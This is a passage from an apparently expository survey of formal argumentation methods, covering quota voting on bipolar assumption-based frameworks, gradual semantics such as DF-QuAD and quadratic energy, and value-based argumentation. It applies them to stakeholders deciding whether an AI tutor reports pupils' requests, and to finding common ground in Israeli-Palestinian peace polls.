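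The translation depends on knowing what people meant, which most of them have probably never considered. Organisers could ask the parent, "Would you still want the tutor to report if it did not make grading fairer?" A "no" indicates necessary support. They could ask the teacher whether fairer grading would settle the matter, and a "yes" indicates deductive support. Anyone who answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second has given an ordinary reason, which bipolar ABA cannot represent.

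### A conflict that nobody holds

Lauren and colleagues' first theorem about this method states that every quota rule and every oligarchic rule preserves conflict-freeness. That is, if no participant sees a conflict within a set of assumptions, the merged framework should not contain one either. This is true for maps that contain only attacks, where each conflict is a single arrow that a participant submitted. It is false when support is added, and Dickie found a counterexample with three participants.

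It uses a chain of three rules that leads from an assumption α to an attack on an assumption β:

δ₂ ← α
δ₁ ← δ₂
β̄ ← δ₁

In the tutor example, let α be K (the report names the pupil), δ₂ be a new assumption J (the report reveals which pupils are struggling), δ₁ be P (reporting breaks privacy) and β be R. Each participant accepts two of the three links.

| | J ← K | P ← J | R̄ ← P | Do K and R conflict? |
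|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | no | yes | yes | no |
| Parent | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pupil | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The teacher doubts that a name shows who is struggling. The parent sees a breach of privacy but does not think it rules out reporting. The pupil does not think revealing who is struggling is a breach. All three can therefore accept {K, R}, a tutor that reports and gives names. But each link in the chain has two votes out of three, so a majority vote accepts the whole chain, and K contradicts R for the group.

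When a set conflicts in the merged framework, the framework contains a complete chain of inference rules from one member of the set to the contrary of another. The proof wrongly infers that at least one participant must have submitted the whole chain. A quota guarantees only that each rule in the chain has q supporters, and these may be different people for different rules. The inference is correct for oligarchic rules, and that half of the theorem stands, because every member of the privileged group has submitted every inference rule that survives.

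Chen published nearly the same example in 2021, with three disputed supports followed by an attack that everybody accepts. Chen did not present it as a correction of Lauren and colleagues.

Whether the group should believe in the conflict depends on the size of the group. If each person judges each link correctly two times in three, as assumed earlier, a link with two supporters and one opponent has a 2/3 chance of being sound. The whole chain of three links then has a (2/3)³ chance, or about 30%, so the majority is probably wrong about the conflict even though it is probably right about each link. With 67 supporters out of 100 for every link, the chain would almost certainly be sound, and the vote would have revealed a real problem that no participant had noticed.

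### Two repairs

Dickie, whose supervisors were two of the three authors of the 2021 paper, found two conditions under which conflict-freeness does survive.

The first condition is that the set is closed for every participant. Suppose such a set contains K and R, and the merged framework contains the chain from K to an attack on R. Somebody submitted J ← K, and since the set is closed for that person, it contains J. Somebody, perhaps someone else, submitted P ← J, so the set also contains P. Whoever submitted R̄ ← P then sees a conflict, because the set contains both P and R. So a set that is closed for everyone can conflict for the group only if it already conflicts for a member. In the counterexample, {K, R} fails the condition because the parent is committed to J and P, and the pupil to J.

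This requirement is strict, since the set must include everything that follows from any stakeholder's rules. The teacher would have to count J as a consequence of K because the parent and the pupil do.

The second condition applies to any set but restricts the quota. Consider all the inference rules that anyone submitted, and look for chains that produce a conflict and contain no superfluous rule. Let E be the number of rules in the longest such chain. With n participants, a quota rule preserves conflict-freeness if

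q > n − n/E.

The proof uses the same counting argument that gave the quota for keeping cycles out of a merged map of attacks. If no one's framework contains all k rules in a conflict chain, each person supports at most k − 1 of them, so the chain can survive the vote only if q ≤ n − n/k. Since k is at most E, a quota above n − n/E rules this out, so any conflict that survives was already in at least one person's framework.

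In the counterexample, n = 3 and E = 3, so the quota must exceed 3 − 3/3 = 2. The majority quota is exactly 2, so only unanimity, a quota of 3, is high enough.

| Longest conflict chain (E) | Lowest safe quota among 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 501 |
| 3 | 667 |
| 5 | 801 |
| 10 | 901 |

If E = 1, every conflict is a direct attack and nomination is safe, as it is for maps without support. Majority voting is safe if each conflict involves at most one support. Long chains raise the quota so high that few contested rules will pass. Consultation organisers could keep E small by asking people to state directly the consequences they care about. The parent would then submit "naming the pupil breaks privacy" as one rule instead of two.

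### What else survives

Every quota rule and every oligarchic rule preserves closedness, meaning that a set closed in every stakeholder's framework is also closed in the combined one. If something outside a set can be derived from its members, some link in the derivation must lead from inside the set to outside it, so the set is not closed in the framework of whoever submitted that link. Lauren and colleagues stated this theorem correctly, but their proof contains the same false step.

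They also claimed that all their rules preserve admissibility when there are at most three assumptions. Dickie showed that this fails too. Let U be a further assumption:

- U: pupils expect their requests to stay private.

The teacher and the parent both think the privacy objection P attacks S (the advance notice), and that anyone who accepts P is committed to U. They defend S differently. The teacher thinks S attacks P itself, while the parent thinks S attacks U, because pupils who have read the notice can't expect privacy. The pupil submits no inference rules. The set {S} is admissible for all three people. A majority vote keeps the attack on S and the support from P to U, which have two votes each, but drops both defences, which have one vote each, so S is left undefended.

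The vote also makes S unacceptable, since S belongs to at least one preferred extension for each person and to none for the group.

The impossibility theorems for frameworks with only attacks also apply to bipolar ABA, because a framework without supports is a special case of it. Together with Dickie's corrections, they give the following results for quota and oligarchic rules.

| If this holds for every participant | Rules that preserve it |
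|---|---|
| A set is closed | All of them |
| A set is conflict-free | Oligarchic rules, and quota rules with q > n − n/E |
| A set is closed and conflict-free | All of them |
| A set is admissible (at least 3 assumptions) | Nomination is the only quota rule |
| An assumption is acceptable (at least 3 assumptions) | Dictatorships only |
| A set is a preferred extension (at least 5 assumptions) | Dictatorships only |

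Nomination works fairly well here. It can assemble chains that nobody holds, but the first repair protects admissible sets because they are closed by definition. If the stakeholders agree on a complete position, with all its consequences, nomination will not make that position conflict with itself.

Dickie then wrote a journal article with the three researchers behind the 2021 paper and one other colleague. In *Aggregating bipolar opinions through bipolar assumption-based argumentation*, Dickie, Lauren and colleagues (2025) prove positive and negative results for all these properties and several others, including the absence of cycles. They illustrate the method and its theorems with a case study that combines opinions on how to treat patients with long COVID. The case study is not meant to show that patients would receive better care. Medicine suits the method because both kinds of support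 are common there. A diagnosis may commit a doctor to a treatment, and a treatment may be acceptable only if a test has ruled something out. Dickie had earlier built the method into ArgSolve, a platform for structured group debate.

### When people disagree only about support

Chen studies a simpler situation, in which everybody accepts the same arguments and attacks but people disagree about which arguments support which. In Chen's example, one argument is that artificial intelligence increases automation and the other is that more people will lose their jobs. Some people think the first supports the second. Others think lower prices and new occupations break the connection.

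Unanimity works well for supports because an argument that everyone can accept remains acceptable after merging. Supports can create conflicts, through supported and secondary attacks, but in Chen's model they never defend anything, because only a direct attack counts as a defence. Removing a support can therefore only make a set of arguments easier to accept. Under unanimity, the group keeps only the supports that every participant accepts, so a set that is conflict-free or admissible for even one participant stays so for the group. When people vote on attacks one at a time, and there are four or more arguments, only a dictatorship can guarantee that an argument everyone can accept remains acceptable. The drawback of unanimity is that a large group will keep hardly any supports, which defeats the purpose of asking for them.

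Whole extensions are harder to preserve. With at least five arguments, any unanimous, grounded, neutral and independent rule that preserves preferred extensions must be a dictatorship, and Chen reaches the same conclusion for stable extensions. The proof uses another chain of three supports and two coalitions, each powerful enough to get a support adopted. The first coalition submits the first link, the second coalition submits the second, and everybody outside their overlap submits the third. Nobody submits all three links, so the group must not adopt all three. Since it adopts the first two, it must reject the third. The same steps as in the theorem about attacks then shrink the winning coalitions to a single person.

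Chen also states the theorem for preferred extensions that must be closed, but the proof does not cover that case. Its example counts a set as closed even though one of its members supports an argument outside it.

Chen suggests, as further work, voting on attacks and supports with different quotas. One such combination keeps every attack that anyone submits but only the supports that everyone submits. Any conflict in the merged framework then consists of one attack and some supports that everyone accepts, so whoever submitted the attack already accepted every part of the conflict. The merged framework therefore preserves conflict-freeness for a group of any size. It can still lose a defence that depends on a disputed support, such as the parent's defence of S.

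### Rejecting an argument without a counterargument

In every method so far that requires complete labellings or extensions, a participant can reject an argument only if something attacks it. For example, E is the claim that the tutor's report is only a flag with no conversation text. Nobody has an objection to E, so the labelling procedure accepts it in the first round. But the parent may doubt E because they have no reason to trust the supplier's description of its own product, and that doubt gives them no attack to draw on the map.

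In *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) argue that such a parent can be rational. Their example is the argument that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. Someone with no evidence to present may still suspect that Alex knows nothing about violins, and may reject the argument unless something removes the doubt.

Admissibility already lets people leave out any argument they like, but it is too permissive. It allows someone to accept all the premises of an argument and ignore its conclusion. Müller and colleagues therefore give each argument an internal structure, with a set of premises and a conclusion. A set of arguments supports a further argument if the premises of that argument all appear among the sentences of the set. They then define two kinds of reasonable position:

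- A *strongly coherent* position is an admissible set that includes every argument it supports, unless it contains information that undercuts the inference, meaning a sentence incompatible with the step from premises to conclusion.
- A *weakly coherent* position is an admissible set that includes every argument it both supports and defends, with the same exception for undercutting information. It may leave out a supported argument that it does not defend.

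Weak coherence matters when the evidence conflicts. In the violin example, a newspaper quotes Clara as saying that Anne-Sophie owns the instrument, while Diego says that Hilary does. A cautious reader may want to accept that Clara said this without taking a view on who owns the violin. Weak coherence permits that position, but strong coherence does not, because Clara's statement is the only premise of the argument that Anne-Sophie is the owner.

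In the tutor example, suppose E rests on the supplier's documentation, and a further argument uses E's conclusion as a premise to infer that the report reveals little about the pupil. Like any participant, the parent may reject E, but if they accept it, they must also accept the further argument unless there is an objection to it.

Müller and colleagues also let people state which sentences they accept, without analysing whole arguments. Someone can hold that the violin is expensive because it is a Stradivarius, while giving no weight to Alex's word. This is closer to what participants do when they tick comments in an online consultation.

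A finite map without cycles has only one complete extension, so people who agree on such a map have nothing left to vote on. If doubt is a legitimate ground for rejecting an argument, two people can agree on the map and still hold different positions, one that includes E and one that leaves it out. The school would then need a vote on arguments even when everyone agrees on the arrows.

It would also need a way to handle doubts, because nobody can answer a doubt that comes without a reason. A parent who dislikes R could claim to doubt every reply to the privacy objection. A sensible procedure would have people name the premise they doubt and say what would settle the doubt. A sample of the reports the tutor sends would probably be enough to settle doubts about E.

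## How can the strength of each opinion be counted?

A map needs numbers as well as arrows to record that a reason is good but outweighed. A *quantitative bipolar framework* adds a function τ that gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before accounting for its attackers and supporters. A *gradual semantics* is a formula that turns base scores into final strengths, written σ. R might then have a strength of 0.54 instead of being in or out.

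### Two formulas

Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, had in mind decisions that involve several stakeholders with conflicting views. Their formula, DF-QuAD, combines all the attackers of an argument into one number and all its supporters into another:

v⁻ = 1 − Π (1 − σ(b)), over all attackers b
v⁺ = 1 − Π (1 − σ(c)), over all supporters c

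The chance that at least one of several independent events happens has the same form, so extra attackers push v⁻ towards 1 but never past it. The difference between the two numbers then moves the argument a up or down from its base score:

σ(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) · (v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ ≥ v⁺
σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) · (v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ > v⁻

The *quadratic energy* formula, which Potyka published in 2018, adds strengths up instead:

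E = Σ σ(c) − Σ σ(b)
h(x) = max(x, 0)² / (1 + max(x, 0)²)
σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) · h(E) − τ(a) · h(−E)

Suppose R has a base score of 0.5. It is supported by G (reports help fair grading), which scores 0.8, and attacked by P (the breach of privacy), which scores 0.6, and M (the tutor will mistake ordinary practice for graded work), which scores 0.3. No other arguments support or attack these three, so they keep their base scores. Under DF-QuAD, the attackers combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, which is less than G's 0.8, so R rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54. Under quadratic energy, E = 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, so R falls to about 0.495. If the school adopts rules that score above 0.5, the tutor reports under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy.

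Now let S, the advance notice, attack P with a strength of 0.8.

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| R without S | 0.54 | 0.495 |
| P after S attacks it | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| R with S | 0.71 | 0.51 |

In a map without numbers, one unanswered reply defeats the privacy objection completely. With numbers, the reply only weakens P, which is closer to how most people treat a partly answered objection. The two formulas also treat small objections differently. Ten attackers with a strength of 0.1 each add up to 1 under quadratic energy, which is enough to outweigh G, but they combine to only 0.65 under DF-QuAD, which is not.

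One can also measure how much a participant's arguments matter by deleting them and recalculating. For example, the parent might have contributed both P and M in the earlier map without S. Under DF-QuAD, R rises from 0.54 to 0.75 without P, to 0.60 without M, and to 0.90 without either. Together, the parent's arguments lower R by 0.36, more than the sum of their separate effects (0.21 and 0.06). *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) defines several such measures for groups of arguments. In one of its examples, two arguments each weaken a claim alone but strengthen it together. A report that lists the effect of each argument separately can therefore mislead people about a participant's overall influence.

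### What a sensible formula should do

Researchers compare these formulas by their general properties. Four of them matter here:

- **Balance**: an argument does not end above its base score if its attackers are stronger than its supporters, or below it if its supporters are stronger. If the two sides are equal, it stays where it started.
- **Monotonicity**: a higher base score, stronger supporters or weaker attackers never lower an argument's strength.
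- **Strict monotonicity**: such a change always raises it.
- **Duality**: if one argument's supporters are another's attackers and vice versa, and their base scores mirror each other around 0.5, then so do their strengths.

Both formulas satisfy balance, monotonicity and duality, yet they disagree about R. They can do so because these definitions use "stronger" narrowly. One group of arguments is at least as strong as another if each argument in the second can be paired with a different argument in the first that is at least as strong. G is stronger than either P or M, but one supporter cannot be paired with two attackers. Neither side of R therefore counts as stronger, as is probably the case in most real disputes, so balance does not rule out either formula's result.

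DF-QuAD fails strict monotonicity because once one attacker has a strength of 1, v⁻ is 1 and further attackers have no effect. Under quadratic energy, further attackers always have an effect, provided the base score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Duality is more a choice than a requirement of logic. It treats reasons for and against a rule the same way, but a school might think that anyone who wants to report on children should have the burden of proof. The school could then keep the formula and start R at 0.3.

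### Where the numbers come from

Votes are the obvious source of base scores. *Social Abstract Argumentation* (Leite and Martins, 2011) added voting to Dung's frameworks with online social networks in mind. Eğilmez and colleagues complained that debate websites let spectators vote for the winning side but not on the arguments. In *Extending Social Abstract Argumentation with Votes on Attacks* (2014), they let people vote on the attacks between arguments too, since people may find one attack much more convincing than another.

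Rago and Toni (2017), in *Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling*, give an explicit rule. Each participant votes for an argument, against it or neutrally, and its base score is

τ(a) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (votes for − votes against) / number of participants.

With ten participants, eight votes for and none against give 0.9, and three on each side give 0.5. DF-QuAD then does the rest.

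An argument that nobody has voted on also gets 0.5, so it can attack or support others with considerable force. In a large consultation, each person sees only a fraction of the arguments. If a seventh of participants see an argument and all of them approve of it, its base score is only 0.57. Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation*, likewise let people abstain, but a consultation would do better to distinguish between people who abstain and people who never saw the argument.

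Rago and Toni's method is most useful for finding missing reasons. Suppose ten people vote on R and on G, a reason for R. Four support R and six oppose it, while eight agree with G and two disagree. At least four people must then accept G but reject R. If such a voter accepts no objection to R, Rago and Toni call the voter irrational, though they allow that the map may lack the voter's real objection. They invite the voter to add one during the poll. In their Brexit example, a voter agrees that EU immigration policies are bad for Britain but opposes leaving, and the missing reason is that membership is good for world peace.

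The scores themselves are less convincing. With G as the only other argument, R rises from 0.4 to 0.88, although most people voted against it. Suppose the poll then prompts R's six opponents to add P, and they vote for it while the other four people vote against it. P gets 0.6 and R falls to 0.52, which is still above the midpoint even though six out of ten people have rejected the rule and explained why. The formula weights G by how many people agree with it, but people can agree with a reason and think it trivial. With the same votes on G and P, quadratic energy would put R at 0.42.

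Another option is to ask people which arguments matter more to them, since ranking arguments is easier than giving each a number. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose functions that turn such a ranking into base scores in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*. A ranking doesn't show how much more one argument matters than another, so the function has to supply those differences.

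A language model can also assign the base scores, as in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), where the AI agent that writes an argument also scores it. The paper warns that the resulting strengths are for comparison and are not calibrated probabilities. Its formula gives an argument without attackers or supporters a strength between 0.50 and 0.73 whatever its base score, which violates balance. Strengths from such a system may look like measurements of public opinion even when no member of the public has given an opinion.

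### Letting people rate the links

People disagree about consequences as well as values. A teacher and a parent may both think it would be bad if pupils stopped asking the tutor for help, but the parent might expect reporting to have that effect while the teacher does not.

Ganzer-Ripoll, Criado and colleagues (2018) began with a simpler model in *Combining Social Choice Theory and Argumentation*. Participants label each argument in, out or undecided, and everyone accepts the same links. In their example, three neighbours discuss a norm requiring them to take fixed turns clearing leaves from the street at 6 a.m. Two arguments oppose the norm: the schedule is too rigid, and 6 a.m. is too early. The second also supports the first. A third argument, that the norm shares the work fairly, supports it. Two neighbours accept the norm and one rejects it. Two think 6 a.m. is too early, one thinks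 the schedule is too rigid, and all three find the division of work fair.

The researchers compare several ways to combine the labels. A majority vote accepts the norm. A "support first" rule starts with the arguments that have no reasons for or against them and works towards the norm, using the votes on an argument only when the reasons for and against it are tied. This rule accepts that 6 a.m. is too early, therefore accepts that the schedule is too rigid, and rejects the norm by two reasons to one. A "balanced" rule gives equal weight to the vote on an argument and to the reasons for and against it. It leaves the claim about rigidity undecided and accepts the norm.

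Only the support-first and balanced rules guarantee what Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues call coherence, meaning that the group never accepts an argument with more reasons against it than for it, or rejects one with more reasons for it than against it. But these rules can overrule a unanimous vote. The researchers accept this because they would rather have a coherent group than one that unanimously accepts two contradictory arguments.

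In a later paper, the same team let people rate the links. Ganzer, Criado and colleagues (2023), in *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning*, have each participant give every statement a value v from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and every link an acceptance w from 0 to 1. The links lead from a proposal to its consequences. The model estimates what a person should think of a statement s from its consequences:

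e(s) = Σ w(r) · v(sᵣ) / Σ w(r),

where r runs over the links from s and sᵣ is the consequence at the end of each link. A person is coherent if e(s) is close to v(s) for every statement. The model does not require this, since real people often want things whose consequences they dislike.

In one example, three residents give a plan for a sports centre values of 0.9, −0.5 and −0.5. The *direct* method averages these values, which gives −0.03. The *indirect* method averages the three estimates e(s), which gives 0.08, so a town that adopted any plan with a positive score would build the centre. The *recursive* method uses only opinions about the final consequences and works back from them, which gives −0.33.

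The recursive method always produces a coherent result, but here the result is strange. All three residents gave lower crime the maximum value of 1, yet the group's value for it is −0.33. The only recorded consequence of lower crime is higher house prices, which two of them dislike. Mixing in some of the direct average does not solve the problem. The direct average's weight must be below ε/2 to guarantee that the group's values and estimates differ by less than ε, but above one half to guarantee a positive score for something that everybody rates 1. Because ε is less than 1, no weight can meet both conditions.

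The estimate is also flawed when a proposal has only one recorded consequence, because w cancels out of the formula. A disaster that people consider barely possible then counts as much as a certain one. Organisers could partly correct this by recording a neutral "nothing much changes" as another consequence.

The recursive method is fast enough for large debates. Ganzer and colleagues ran it on simulated debates with up to 200 statements and five million participants, and each run took less than 1.6 seconds on a desktop computer.

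### Common ground between Israelis and Palestinians

In *Argumentation for Common Ground* (August 2026), Cavatorta and Rago use quantitative frameworks to look for peace agreements that both Israelis and Palestinians could accept. The method would carry over to AI rules if each agreement were treated as a possible specification and each clause as a rule in it.

Every citizen has a framework with three layers. The top layer contains an argument for each possible agreement, and the middle layer contains the clauses. Arguments in both layers have a base score of 0.5. The bottom layer contains the citizen's reasons, which attack or support clauses or other reasons. A clause the citizen endorses supports every agreement that includes it and attacks every agreement that leaves it out. A clause the citizen does not endorse does the opposite.

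The merged framework is the union of all the citizens' frameworks. These frameworks share the agreements, but each citizen's clauses and reasons stay separate, so one can trace every contribution to its author, and the same reason may appear several times. An agreement counts as common ground, or part of the "zone of possible agreement", if its strength in the merged framework exceeds 0.5.

Cavatorta and Rago prove that two citizens who disagree on every clause with equal strength have no common ground. If two citizens endorse the same clauses, the agreement containing exactly those clauses ranks first, provided that every clause has some strength and the formula satisfies balance and strict monotonicity. Cavatorta and Rago therefore reject DF-QuAD and use quadratic energy.

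With quadratic energy, the top layer ranks agreements in the same order as the total net scores of the clauses they include. A clause's net score is the sum of its strengths for the parties that endorse it, minus the sum of its strengths for those that do not. The reasons affect the ranking only by determining how strong each clause is.

#### A test on survey data

The first test uses a 2025 survey by Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, in which 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians ranked agreements from a set of 64. The agreements combined eight clauses, such as a freeze on settlements, a Palestinian state with land swaps, and Jerusalem as a joint capital. The survey did not record reasons, so the test has no bottom layer, and it has one framework for each side instead of one for each citizen. The strength of a clause is the margin by which a side prefers agreements with it to agreements without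 it, or the reverse, so a split of 70% to 30% gives a strength of 0.4.

The target was the share of all respondents, from both populations together, who ranked each agreement above the status quo. The method's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.448 with this target, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The Kendall correlation was 0.293, so the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a moderate match, and it is less impressive because the clause strengths came from the same survey as the target.

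Cavatorta and Rago also tested the method as a classifier. A majority of all respondents preferred 56 of the 64 agreements to the status quo, and the method marked 63 as better. Its precision, the share of marked agreements that the majority preferred, was 0.873. Its recall, the share of preferred agreements that it marked, was 0.982. Marking all 64 would have scored higher on both measures, with 0.875 and 1.0. The figures also imply that the method marked all eight agreements that the majority did not prefer and left out one that it did. Cavatorta and Rago acknowledge that the target was easy. The rank correlation is more informative, and it shows that adding up preferences for clauses roughly predicts how people rank whole agreements. It does not show whether adding people's reasons would improve the prediction.

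This test compared each agreement's strength with that of the status quo, not with the 0.5 threshold. The strengths of an agreement and its exact opposite add up to 1 by duality, so at most half of the 256 agreements possible with eight clauses can have a strength above 0.5.

#### A test on published polls

The other test does include reasons. Cavatorta and Rago used a language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, to find reasons for and against the eight changes in opinion-poll reports, and checked every candidate by hand. They kept 29 reasons from seven reports published in 2024 and 2025. Of the 14 Israeli reasons, 2 favoured a change and 12 opposed one. Of the 15 Palestinian reasons, 11 were in favour and 4 against. Each reason's base score was the percentage in the poll, so if 69% of Palestinians were satisfied with a prisoner release, that reason supported the clause with a score of 0.69.

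Unrestricted access to holy sites, which both sides endorsed, appeared in more common-ground agreements than any other change. A mutual amnesty for prisoners came next, and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people came last. The more the balance of reasons favored a clause, the more agreements included it, which Cavatorta and Rago find encouraging. However, the formula guarantees this pattern if one counts over all 256 agreements. If an agreement that includes only the weaker of two clauses passes the threshold, replacing that clause with the stronger one can only raise its score. The test shows that one can build such a framework from published polls alone, but it had no independent measure of which agreements people would accept.

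### Common ground that one side likes least

In the paper's example of an Israeli and a Palestinian, an agreement passes the threshold even though one of them ranks it last. The two possible clauses are a freeze on settlement building, which only the Palestinian endorses, and Palestinian recognition of Israel, which only the Israeli endorses.

| Agreement | Freeze | Recognition | Israeli's rank | Palestinian's rank | Merged rank |
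|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ (status quo) | no | no | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| P₂ | yes | no | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| P₃ | no | yes | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| P₄ | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The common ground is {P₃, P₄}. P₄ is a compromise, but P₃ gives the Israeli everything and the Palestinian nothing. P₃ is included because the Israeli's views on the two clauses have a greater total strength than the Palestinian's. P₂ is the exact opposite of P₃, so it falls below 0.5 by the same amount that P₃ exceeds it. Whenever two people disagree on every clause, the common ground will include the ideal agreement of the one whose views have the greater total strength. People might therefore benefit from exaggerating their views, but Cavatorta and Rago assume that they state their opinions truthfully.

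A strength above 0.5 means that the merged reasons support an agreement on balance. It doesn't show that both sides would find the agreement acceptable, which is what negotiators want to know. Merging leaves each person's clause strengths unchanged, so those strengths can be used for a stricter test. If an agreement had to exceed 0.5 in both people's own frameworks, only P₄ would pass.

Cavatorta and Rago mention two alternatives to the threshold and leave their formal guarantees to future work. The first takes the k strongest agreements, which gives P₄ for k = 1 but P₃ again for k = 2. The second requires a Pareto improvement on the status quo: nobody is worse off than under P₁ and somebody is better off. Only P₄ meets this condition. For rules that people with opposed interests must live under, the Pareto test or the separate thresholds seem much safer than the merged score, but with many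 participants, either would give each of them a veto.

The union also gives larger groups more weight. If a school merged the frameworks of 300 parents and 10 teachers, the parents would usually decide the result simply because there are more of them, however good the teachers' reasons were. Both tests used one framework per group, which avoids this, but someone then has to decide what counts as a group.

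### Clauses that depend on each other

Because clauses contribute separately, the strongest agreement includes every clause with a positive net score, as a weighted vote on each clause would. The method therefore cannot represent the view of a parent who accepts reports to the teacher only if they contain no conversation text. Cavatorta and Rago suggest that attacks and supports by *sets* of arguments might capture such conditions.

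Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, had already used such sets to bring gradual semantics to assumption-based argumentation (ABA). They give each assumption a base score and let several assumptions jointly attack or support another. In their example, a picnic is a bad idea if bad weather is forecast and no friends are around. Ordinary ABA rejects the picnic however doubtful those two assumptions are. With base scores, the attack is weaker when the assumptions are more doubtful. Multiplying their scores and applying DF-QuAD leaves a picnic with a base score of 1 at a strength of 0.98 when the two assumptions have scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and at 0 when both have a score of 1. In the same way, "the tutor reports" and "reports include the conversation" could together attack the assumption that pupils' privacy is safe, though neither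 would alone.

If the assumptions form a cycle, the method starts from the base scores and repeatedly updates all the strengths until they settle. They may never settle, in which case the arguments have no final strengths to compare. In experiments on artificial frameworks, versions of Rapberger and colleagues' method settled in 90% of cases, compared with about 70% for a method that first translated the assumptions into ordinary arguments.

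## How can stakeholders with different values and norms settle what an AI system should do?

A base score records how strong an argument is, but not why the teacher and the parent would score it differently. They may agree about all the facts, and both may value pupils' privacy and pupils' honesty about whose work they hand in, but still reach opposite verdicts on the reporting rule R because they rank privacy and honesty differently. Value-based argumentation records these rankings. A later proposal, the Jiminy advisor, doesn't use them and starts from the norms that each stakeholder wants a machine to follow.

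### Attacks that fail for some audiences

Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, describes two people who disagree about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other objects that enterprise should be rewarded. Neither will withdraw, though the first may agree that rewarding enterprise is right, just not at the expense of equality. Dung's frameworks cannot represent this position, because in them an unanswered attack always succeeds.

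A value-based framework adds a set of values, a function val that gives each argument the value it promotes, and a ranking of the values. People who share a ranking form an *audience*. For a given audience, A defeats B if A attacks B and the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A). An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. Each audience deletes the attacks that fail and applies a semantics to the remaining graph, which *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) calls the defeat graph.

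In the tutor example, let the privacy objection P promote privacy and let R promote honesty. For a parent who ranks privacy first, P defeats R. For a teacher who ranks honesty first, the attack fails and both arguments stand. The teacher thinks the objection is a good one and keeps the rule anyway. (Two actions that the tutor cannot both carry out need attacks in both directions. At least one of these always succeeds, so no audience ends up accepting both.)

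The advance notice S complicates matters, because someone has to decide which value it promotes.

| Attacks besides P on R | Value of S | Privacy ranked first | Honesty ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (S left out) | – | {P} | {P, R} |
| S attacks P | honesty | {S, P} | {S, R} |
| S and P attack each other | honesty | {P} | {S, R} |
| S attacks P | privacy | {S, R} | {S, R} |

The third row shows the deadlock that left the grounded extension empty when the map had no values, but each audience now has one clear answer. Bench-Capon shows that this happens whenever no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. In a cycle with more than one value, some argument for the highest-ranked value is attacked by an argument for a lower-ranked one. That attack fails and breaks the cycle, and once every cycle is broken, only one extension is left. *Algorithms and Complexity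 Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) rules out single-value cycles in its definition of a value-based framework.

The second and fourth rows have the same arrows but different labels. If S is about the school being open with its pupils, it promotes honesty, and a parent who ranks privacy first can dismiss it. If S is about letting pupils protect themselves, it promotes privacy, and the same parent must accept R. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the person who assigns the labels may decide the dispute without anyone noticing.

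### What every audience must accept

Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if it belongs to the preferred extension under every ranking of the values, *subjectively acceptable* if it belongs under only some, and *indefensible* if it belongs under none. In the second row of the table, S is objectively acceptable, while P and R are subjectively acceptable. In the fourth row, R becomes objectively acceptable and P indefensible. Objectively acceptable rules are attractive to someone drafting a specification because nobody has to change their priorities to accept them.

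Bench-Capon's main example is a puzzle from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out, and uses some of hers. There are six arguments:

- a (life): one may use another person's property to save one's own life.
- b (property): Hal must replace or pay for what he took.
- c (life): nobody should die because they are too poor to pay.
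- d (property): even starvation does not excuse theft.
- e (life): Hal has endangered Carla, who may need the insulin.
- f (life): nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's.

In this example, b attacks a and e, c attacks b, d and f both attack c, a attacks d and f, and e attacks a. For people who rank life first, b's attack on e fails, so e is accepted and a is rejected. With a rejected, d and f are accepted, which defeats c and leaves b accepted. For people who rank property first, c's attack on b fails, so b is accepted and a and e are rejected. Again d and f are accepted and c is rejected. Both groups therefore accept b, d and f. Even people who value life over property must conclude that Hal has to replace the insulin, because the only attack on b is the poverty argument, c, which is defeated by another argument about life.

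A small change in the facts can overturn this result. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, argument e no longer applies. People who rank life first accept a and c, while people who rank property first accept b, d and f, so no argument is objectively acceptable. "Every audience" means every ranking of the values, given the arguments people have thought of so far. Bench-Capon also gives methods for finding a new argument that would change a particular argument's status.

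With more than two values, a group may not need to agree on a full ranking of them. An argument can be acceptable to everyone who agrees on part of the ranking, even if they disagree about the rest. This is useful because ten values have more than 3.6 million full rankings, far too many for a committee to go through.

Facts need separate treatment because nobody should be able to dismiss evidence by ranking a value above it. Bench-Capon assigns factual arguments the value that the audience ranks highest, so their attacks on other arguments always succeed. If the school's trial shows that the tutor often mistakes ordinary practice for graded work, a teacher cannot reject that finding by saying that honesty comes first.

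### How much agreement is enough?

If the audiences still disagree, the school may want to know by how much. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) is named after a management practice in which people argue about a decision and then all carry it out, including those who lost the argument. The paper measures whether a group agrees enough for this to work.

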